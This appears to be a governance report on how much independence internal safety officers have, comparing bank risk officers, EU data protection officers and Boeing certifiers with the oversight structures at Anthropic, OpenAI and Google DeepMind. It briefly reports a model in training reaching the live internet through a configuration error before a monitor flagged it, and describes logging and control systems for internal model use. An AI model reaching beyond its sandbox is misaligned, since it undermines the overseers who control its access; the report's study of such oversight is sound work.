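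A 2014 Federal Reserve rule requires the chief risk officer of a large US bank to report to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive.

### The problem of cause

Neither study proves that strong risk officers made banks safer, because cautious banks may both take fewer risks and appoint stronger officers. Suppose that risk officers have no effect, and that 50 of 100 banks are cautious and lose 20% in a crisis, while the other 50 are aggressive and lose 50%. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the aggressive ones have strong risk officers, the banks with strong officers will lose 26% on average and the others 44%.

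| | Cautious banks | Aggressive banks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong risk officer | 40 | 10 | 26% |
| Weak risk officer | 10 | 40 | 44% |

A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that a strong officer saves a bank 18 percentage points.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule out permanent differences in caution between banks by comparing each bank with itself in other years. Tail risk was still lower after a bank strengthened its risk management, so those differences cannot explain the whole result. But a bank's caution can also change over time. For example, a new chief executive might cut back trading and promote the risk officer in the same year, and the drop in risk from the trading cuts would then appear to come from the officer's promotion.

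They therefore also used a source of change from outside each bank. Most banks strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia. Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's later score from the average improvement at other banks of similar size, and banks with higher predicted scores still had lower tail risk. This method works only if the other banks' improvements were unrelated to the bank's later risk in any other way. That is doubtful, because a 1999 law let banks expand into new businesses, and banks of similar size may have responded to it similarly. Ellul and Yerramilli believe that risk officers restrain banks and that changing attitudes to risk affect both risk management and risk-taking, but they say the two effects are very hard to separate. Aebi and colleagues had no comparable test because they found no suitable outside source of change.

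The banks with the highest tail risk in 1998, the year of the Russian crisis, had weaker risk management over the next decade than similar banks, and did not strengthen it any faster. This is another reason to suspect that a bank's culture matters. If AI developers behave like these banks, the companies that most need a strong safety officer will be among the least likely to appoint one voluntarily.

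A legal requirement would solve only part of this problem, since a reluctant company can appoint someone with little power. Only 40% of the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, when the financial crisis was at its worst.

Both studies also mainly measure harm to banks and their shareholders. A risk officer who prevents a ruinous loan protects the owners' money, but a safety officer may have to oppose something profitable for the owners and dangerous to everyone else. Even at banks, investors rewarded strong risk management only during the crisis, although banks with higher scores were somewhat more profitable in other years too. A chief executive judged on this year's share price would have little reason to pay for strong risk management.

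### Europe's data protection officers

EU law gives data protection officers much of the independence that bank risk officers lack. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to have one if it is a public body, if its main business involves monitoring people on a large scale, or if it handles large amounts of sensitive data. The officer advises on privacy law and checks whether the organisation follows it.

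The employer may not tell the officer how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to top management, cooperates with the national privacy regulator and serves as its contact. The employer must also give the officer enough resources and involve the officer in all data protection matters in good time. If the employer breaks these rules, the regulator can fine it up to €10 million or, for a business, 2% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher.

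More than 700,000 organisations had registered data protection officers by 2023, so the role is by far the largest trial of protected officers inside companies. That year the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, asked how the system was working. Its *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) combines 17,490 replies. The figures below are averages or medians across countries.

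| Legal requirement | Replies |
|---|---|
| No instructions | 14% said the officer received instructions about the job |
| No dismissal or penalty for doing the job | Between 0% and 4.35%, depending on the country, reported one |
| Reporting to top management | 17% expected no reports; 45% expected one or two a year |
| Enough resources | 91% said yes in surveys of private organisations, 66% in surveys of public ones |
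| Involvement in all data protection matters | 23% said the organisation always consulted the officer |

The EDPB called the results encouraging in a press release, and those on instructions are, since a large majority of officers apparently work without them. But organisations supplied 86% of the replies and officers only 14%. A commentator quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that organisations had an obvious incentive to present themselves well, because a poor answer could prompt an investigation.

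About 55% of organisations said their officer always had enough information to do the job, but only 40% of officers said the same. Some of this gap may reflect differences between countries, because most regulators surveyed either organisations or officers, not both. The figures on dismissal are probably the least reliable, since dismissed officers are unlikely to receive the questionnaire.

How an officer is funded can also limit their independence, even if nobody tells them what to do. Fewer than half of the officers with a budget controlled it themselves. One regulator warned that an officer whose budget depends on management may fear cuts and so hesitate to criticise the organisation.

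Some regulators enforce the rules on data protection officers. Belgium's regulator issued eight decisions about these officers between April 2020 and August 2023, on problems such as conflicts of interest and failure to let the officer report to top management. Enforcement gives officers some leverage, because a manager who ignores them may cost the company money.

### When the officer has a conflict of interest

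Strong protection against dismissal can also keep the wrong person in the job. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this risk in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). FC chaired the works council, which represents staff, at the German chipmaker X-FAB. In 2015 he also became data protection officer for the company and several related firms. The companies removed him from that post in December 2017 at the request of the state's privacy regulator. X-FAB argued that the two roles conflicted. FC sued to keep the post and won in two German courts.

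German law allowed an employer to remove a data protection officer only for a serious reason, even if the removal had nothing to do with the officer's work. The CJEU accepted that a country can give officers this extra protection, as long as an employer can still remove one who is unqualified, does the job badly or has a conflict of interest.

It also explained what counts as a conflict of interest. Officers may hold another job in the same organisation, but not one in which they decide why and how it uses personal data, because they would be reviewing their own decisions. National courts must apply this test to the facts of each case. In June 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled for X-FAB, more than five years after the dismissal.

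The test is easy to adapt to AI. A research director who decides which models staff may use, and with which safeguards, should not also be the officer who checks those decisions. However, the EDPB's survey suggests that many organisations do not follow even a clear rule like this. In the typical country, 17% of respondents said the data protection officer took part in decisions about processing personal data. In seven countries, more than a fifth said the officer belonged to top management.

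### Boeing's certifiers

Some Boeing employees have more power than a data protection officer because they can withhold an approval that the company needs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets manufacturers carry out some safety checks and approvals on its behalf. Boeing received its current authority, called an Organization Designation Authorization, in 2009, according to Aviation News' *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*. Boeing pays the engineers and inspectors who do this work, but they are supposed to decide as the FAA would.

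Before the 2009 arrangement, engineers with similar powers were also on Boeing's payroll but dealt directly with specialists at the FAA. Under the new arrangement, they answered to managers at Boeing. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the certifiers who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. A House committee reported in 2020 that several of Boeing's certifiers had known about a 2012 simulator test in which a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software. The pilot had considered the result catastrophic. None of these certifiers told the FAA, even though they had access, expertise and a connection to the regulator.

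Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA now approves each certifier and must assign one of its advisers to certifiers at large manufacturers. Certifiers can speak to the FAA directly, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can be fined personally. A personal fine deters supervisors more than a fine on the company, which shareholders pay.

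The act also ordered an expert review (Forecast International, *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing's Safety Culture*, 2024). According to the panel's report, which the FAA published in February 2024, the experts conducted more than 250 interviews, read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Koenig (2024), reporting for the Associated Press, highlighted a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety.

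Certifiers told the panel that managers had treated them differently, and sometimes reassigned them, after they made decisions against Boeing's interests. According to 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* (2024), the panel acknowledged that Boeing had reorganised the unit to deter retaliation, but found that the structure "still allows opportunities for retaliation to occur", including through decisions about pay. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reported that some employees had not received an expected pay rise after raising safety concerns. Boeing said it strictly prohibits retaliation.

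Interviews cannot show why a particular employee missed a pay rise, and the reports of the panel's work do not include the number of cases. But fear can keep certifiers silent even if managers never punish anyone. A missed pay rise is also much harder to challenge than a dismissal, because a manager can always give another reason for it. A law that protects officers only from dismissal would therefore leave companies easier ways to pressure them.

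The panel found that the FAA, as well as Boeing, had overruled certifiers' findings. A certifier who expects the regulator to side with the company has little reason to report a disagreement to the regulator.

The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) records that the agency accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for safety violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It said an employee outside the certification unit had pressed a certifier to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the certifier had found the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The reforms had not stopped the pressure, but the FAA had discovered it and could punish Boeing. Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some final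 safety certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a task the agency had taken back after the crashes and later production problems.

### What company officers lack

| Officer | Outside body | Protection from dismissal | Power to stop something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's chief risk officer | Bank supervisors may ask questions | Usually none specific to the post | Only if the bank grants it |
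| EU data protection officer | Privacy regulator | The employer may not dismiss the officer for doing the job | None; the officer advises |
| Boeing certifier | FAA | The law forbids interference by supervisors | Can withhold an approval |
| US inspector general | Congress | The president must give notice and reasons | None; the inspector general recommends |

Most companies' risk and compliance officers have no legal right to report to anyone outside the company. They report to managers or the board, and confidentiality agreements often restrict what they can tell anyone else. Even a data protection officer has no general duty to report the employer's violations to the regulator. By contrast, an inspector general must keep Congress informed, and that duty also protects the inspector general. An officer who has to report a problem can tell an angry chief executive that the law required it,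 while one who is merely allowed to report it has to take responsibility for the decision.

Company officers are also easier to dismiss. Most American employees work "at will", meaning the employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. The dismissals of inspectors general were public and prompted lawsuits and questions in Congress. A company can replace its risk officer and announce only that the officer is leaving to pursue new opportunities. Whistleblower laws prohibit some forms of retaliation, but the employee usually has to bring a claim after losing the job, and a settlement may require the employee to stay silent.

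British employees have more protection than American ones, but Paul Moore, the head of regulatory risk at the bank HBOS, still lost his job in 2004 after warning the board that the bank was growing too fast for its controls. He accepted a settlement that restricted what he could say. He told his story to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, after the government had rescued the bank. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that HBOS had made its central risk function weak by design.

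The regulator had known of Moore's allegations since 2004. HBOS had hired its auditor, KPMG, to investigate them, and KPMG found that the bank had not dismissed him for raising concerns. The regulator accepted that the bank's changes to its risk function were appropriate. A safety officer with a right to contact a regulator could get the same response unless the regulator examines the records itself instead of relying on an investigator the company has chosen and paid.

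## Safety officers and internal audit at AI developers

AI developers largely decide for themselves how much authority their safety officers have. Anthropic gives one employee a formal role, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely mainly on groups of senior staff. All three have published some of their rules, but the published rules leave out much of what an officer would need to know in a dispute with the chief executive.

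### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risk. The version in force since 8 July puts one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying it out. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources and interprets the policy where it is unclear.

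Anthropic writes a risk report every three to six months. The officer's most important power is to decide, with the chief executive, whether the report's assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow. They then send the report, their decision and the staff's comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risks competitors already create.

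Anthropic does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Its policy also has no rule on who appoints the officer, sets their pay or can dismiss them, and it gives the officer no express right to search the internal use log. The officer can probably see most records by asking, but a written right would matter if someone refused.

Once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The firm could find that a deployment lacked the officer's required approval, but it does not judge whether the officer's decisions were sensible.

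In 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, according to AI Productivity. The July policy does not name the current holder, and it matters a good deal whether that person is a founder. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that a company held by the seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on almost everything except the election of most directors. A founder in the post would be hard to remove, but would also have a large financial stake in the company and long ties to the chief executive, a fellow founder. An officer from outside this group would be more independent but much easier to remove.

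The trust offers some reassurance because it elects a majority of the board, and its trustees are not allowed to hold company stock directly. Such a board might well defend an officer who had refused a dangerous request from the chief executive. But the policy gives neither the board nor the trust a formal role in dismissing the officer, so the directors would have to hear about the dispute in time and choose to act. Anthropic could fix this by requiring the trust's consent to remove the officer, much as the Voice of America's director can be removed only with a board's approval.

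### OpenAI's committees and checkpoints

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leadership, which can accept or reject them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. It is less clear whether the committee could stop staff from using a model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

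After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI added checks that cover internal use. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, staff use and release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. This improves on laws that apply only at release. However, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves unclear who must approve staff use and whether anyone outside the research teams always takes part.

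OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and EU law, assigns responsibility to companies rather than to named officers. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in the EU, where its board oversees the most serious risks. The framework covers internal use only "in some cases". It does not give the advisory group or the board committee the right to search internal use logs, and it does not protect members who object.

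OpenAI's own responders see the monitoring first. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September incident in which a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is impressively fast, but catching a model doesn't test whether staff can question an executive.

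### Google DeepMind's councils

In 2025 Google DeepMind described two internal councils. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, which studies the risks of very capable AI and recommends safety measures. The chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the head of responsibility, Helen King, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and projects against the company's principles. Under the framework DeepMind published that February, these councils or a similar Google body had to approve the company's response when a model reached a warning threshold.

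In September 2025 DeepMind extended its safety case reviews beyond public launches to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. These reviews examine a written argument that a model's risks are manageable. Delaney and colleagues point to the concern in the framework about internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control. DeepMind did not specify in these documents whether a council can search internal use logs, who can remove a member, or whether a member may take a concern to a regulator.

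| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | Two councils or another Google body |
| Who decides | The officer and the chief executive | Leadership; a board committee can halt a release | The councils approve responses to warning thresholds |
| Right to search internal use logs | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
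| Protection from dismissal | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from other high-risk industries. Risk governance was one of their four subjects. Grades like these help compare what companies promise, but they can't show whether a safety officer has ever refused a chief executive, which would be a better test.

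### One body to run internal use, another to watch it

Stix and colleagues proposed two bodies specifically for internal use. An Internal Deployment Team would handle the daily work, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise it. Together they would use technical monitoring and human reviewers to enforce a written policy on who may use which model and under what conditions. Levels of access would depend on need and possibly on security clearance.

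The company would also write a system card before staff started using a model, and show it to cleared employees and relevant government agencies. Officials could then learn about a powerful model even if the company never meant to release it.

The division makes sense because a team that handles access requests will face constant pressure to approve them. A separate board, with no project to finish, can ask why the team made an exception. But both bodies would be inside the company, and the board would be unlikely to challenge a chief executive who picked its members.

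### An internal auditor

Banks and listed companies already have internal auditors, who partly solve this problem. They are employed by the company but report directly to its board on whether its controls work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers the choices a developer would have to make about the auditor's scope, staffing, timetable and access.

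The auditor could examine the models, the systems around them, or the way people make decisions. Testing models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive and the results soon go out of date. Auditing decisions is cheap and the findings stay current longer, but procedures can be well documented while the technology fails. Equifax, a credit reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but it had not patched known software flaws. For internal use, an audit of the systems is the best place to start, because it would check whether the log captures what it should and whether anyone acts on the alerts. Every other kind of review depends on those two things.

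Gomez and colleagues compare staffing internal audit with employees, an outside firm or both. Employees know the systems and keep secrets inside the company, but outsiders may accuse the company of "marking one's own homework". An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to very sensitive material and may hope to sell the company other services. They favour a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. They also want a waiting period before engineers audit controls they helped to build. These suggestions are sensible, but if the chief executive is the suspect, whether the chief executive can dismiss the auditor matters more than who employs the auditor.

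Yearly audits are standard in most industries but probably too slow for AI development. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so a developer could release three models between audits. They would reserve quarterly audits, which would take staff away from safety work, for the riskiest areas or the period after an incident. Even the rapid reviews they describe take six to eight weeks, at least as long as Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview before its announcement. Continuous automated checks of the log, with a yearly audit of how the company makes decisions, would suit internal use better.

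An auditor's access could stop at organisation charts and policies, or extend to internal reports, then to interviews and incident records, and finally to logs, code and monitoring systems. To protect secrets, Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, expiring permissions and limits on how much an auditor can retrieve. A retrieval limit does not hinder an auditor who is opening single sessions, but it could prevent a search of the whole log.

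### Commitment 8 of the EU's code

The EU's Code of Practice already asks for something close to this. Its Commitment 8 tells signatories to allocate four kinds of responsibility for serious risks:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees the company's risk management.
- Senior executives, such as the head of research, manage the risks their own work creates.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work.
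- Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the whole process is adequate.

The code treats a company as complying if the monitoring executive does not also run research or product development. A chief science officer would therefore be a poor choice for the monitoring job, although the company could still have its scientist represent it publicly on safety. Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, computing power and information.

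As Gomez and colleagues point out, the code lets the company choose who provides the assurance and how. It also requires the results to go to the company's own governing body. The European AI Office can ask for more, but the code does not require a head of audit to send it adverse findings. Commitment 8 therefore helps most when the board is honest but poorly informed, and does little if the board already knows about a problem and prefers to keep quiet.

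### How a concern leaves the company

Employees can report a concern inside or outside the company. At Anthropic, staff can anonymously report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy to either the safety officer or at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who reported and update the board every quarter. If an allegation concerns the officer, at least one board member must receive it. The policy has no such rule for allegations about the chief executive, which is an odd gap in a system meant to catch misconduct by leaders.

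Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two further channels, one for emergencies and one for general suggestions. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is a good idea because people often stay silent when they are unsure whether what they saw was wrong.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, provided they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers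 must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give those who use it monthly updates on their reports.

The protection covers only employees whose job includes dealing with these risks, so a contractor or an ordinary engineer who notices an unlogged account would have to rely on more general laws. It also does not list outside researchers, journalists or auditors among the people an employee may tell. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend federal protection to contractors and to reports made to Congress. It would also prevent companies from using employment agreements to waive those rights.

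Non-disparagement agreements have been an obstacle to raising safety concerns. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. Anthropic has now committed not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or from revealing that an agreement exists.

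### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had helped write the Apollo report that proposed the two internal bodies.

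In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two advisory bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking anything. They wrote that they had worked with outsiders as their jobs required, while OpenAI was still developing its rules for doing so. They said Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox and reported it within minutes, and that she had already asked the company to remove her access to the inbox. Balesni separately said that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups.

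OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its sensitive-information policy and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI as saying the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter that models must be kept monitorable and was finalising contracts with outside assessors, which it announced the following month.

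Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

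SB 53 has a weakness whoever is right in the dispute. It would not clearly protect an employee who gave METR information, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company. Clear rules on working with outside groups, as requested in the letter, would help, and a company could adopt them immediately. A law could go further by requiring an independent review before a developer dismisses anyone who has been assisting an outside investigation. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had a chance to prove its case to someone who could see the evidence.

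### An executive asks for an unlogged copy

Suppose a developer has adopted Anthropic's July 2026 policy, and its chief executive asks an engineer for a private copy of the newest model, without filters or logging. The chief executive says the copy is for a confidential merger and that a record would create legal risk. Davidson and colleagues warned about this kind of excuse.

The engineer first needs the model's weights. Under security measures that Anthropic planned in 2024, getting them would require a written justification and another employee's approval. So at least the engineer and the approver would know about the request, and either could refuse it, though both ultimately work for the person who made it.

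The policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval for "relevant" deployment decisions but does not specify whether one person's private copy counts. The officer has the power to interpret the policy and could rule that it does, but the policy does not require the engineer to tell the officer about the request. If the officer learns of it and objects, the chief executive can answer that the two of them make the final decision together, and the policy provides no way to break the tie.

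The engineer could file an anonymous report. The board would hear about it in the next quarterly update, or sooner if the company confirmed the report and found a material safety risk. Under Anthropic's policy, the company "may" then give public notice, so outsiders might not learn of it. An engineer with safety duties could tell California's attorney general if they had reasonable cause to suspect a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. A request for a private copy might not meet that standard.

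OpenAI's systems would make the request technically harder. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, which gives each research job an identity number and checks it whenever the job requests model output. Jobs that use agents also need an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that model output stops if Control Room fails. For the chief executive to run an unrecorded job, someone would have to change the system or copy the weights to a machine outside the research cluster, and OpenAI requires approval from several people and detailed logging for access to unreleased weights. This is better protection than a policy alone, as long as the people who maintain the system can refuse an order to change it.

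Now suppose the developer has Apollo's two bodies and an internal auditor who reports to the board. The engineer sends the request to the Internal Deployment Team, which checks it against the access policy. The policy has a level for unfiltered use but none for unlogged use, so the team refuses. The chief executive appeals to the overseeing board, which must decide and give reasons. If someone makes the copy anyway, the auditor can find it by comparing every recorded copy of the weights with the models in the log.

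| Question | Anthropic's policy | Apollo's two bodies with an internal auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve? | A colleague, for the weights; perhaps the officer | The team, then the overseeing board for an exception |
| Who learns of it? | The engineer and colleague; others if someone reports it | The team, the overseeing board and the auditor |
| Who can refuse? | The engineer, the colleague and perhaps the officer | The team and the overseeing board |
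| Who outside is told? | Nobody automatically | Agencies know of the model, but not of this request |

The proposed structure is clearly better on the first three questions, because it doesn't depend on a nervous engineer reporting the boss. It is hardly better on the fourth, because officials would learn from the system card that the model exists, but not that the chief executive wanted a secret copy. The design also needs a rule that no exception to logging takes effect until an outside reviewer has received notice of it. The notice need not reveal the merger, only who asked for the exception, which model it covers, how long it lasts and who approved it. The reviewer could then ask questions.

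Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers restrict misuse by all insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is a recommendation for the industry as a whole, and Anthropic declines to commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

### Credibility without power

Critics can reasonably object that officers like these make a company look safer without making it much safer. A regulator who sees a safety officer, a committee and a hotline may ask fewer questions. The hotline can also delay an outside report if an employee waits for the company to investigate itself. The Boeing certifiers who stayed silent lend the objection some support, as do the banks that gained nothing measurable from putting a risk officer on the executive board.

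Developers can answer that their internal reviews have held models back. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of its internal tools during 24 hours of tests, and OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. These decisions placed a real burden on the companies, but their leaders accepted them, so they are little evidence of what an officer could do against the leaders' wishes.

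One reason to have internal safety officers is that they know where to look, because they know details such as which flag turns off the safety filters. That knowledge is valuable even if they cannot stop anything, provided they can pass it on.

A safety officer who can neither refuse a request nor speak privately to a reviewer probably does more for the company's reputation than for safety. If the officer can do only one, speaking to the reviewer matters more when the suspect is the chief executive, who could overrule a refusal but could not undo a disclosure. The FRONTIER Act's proposed audit of how developers empower their senior safety staff could check whether officers have these powers. The auditor should ask for a list of every request the officer has refused and what happened next. An empty list might mean that nobody had asked for anything dangerous, so the auditor should also ask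 the engineers whether anyone had.
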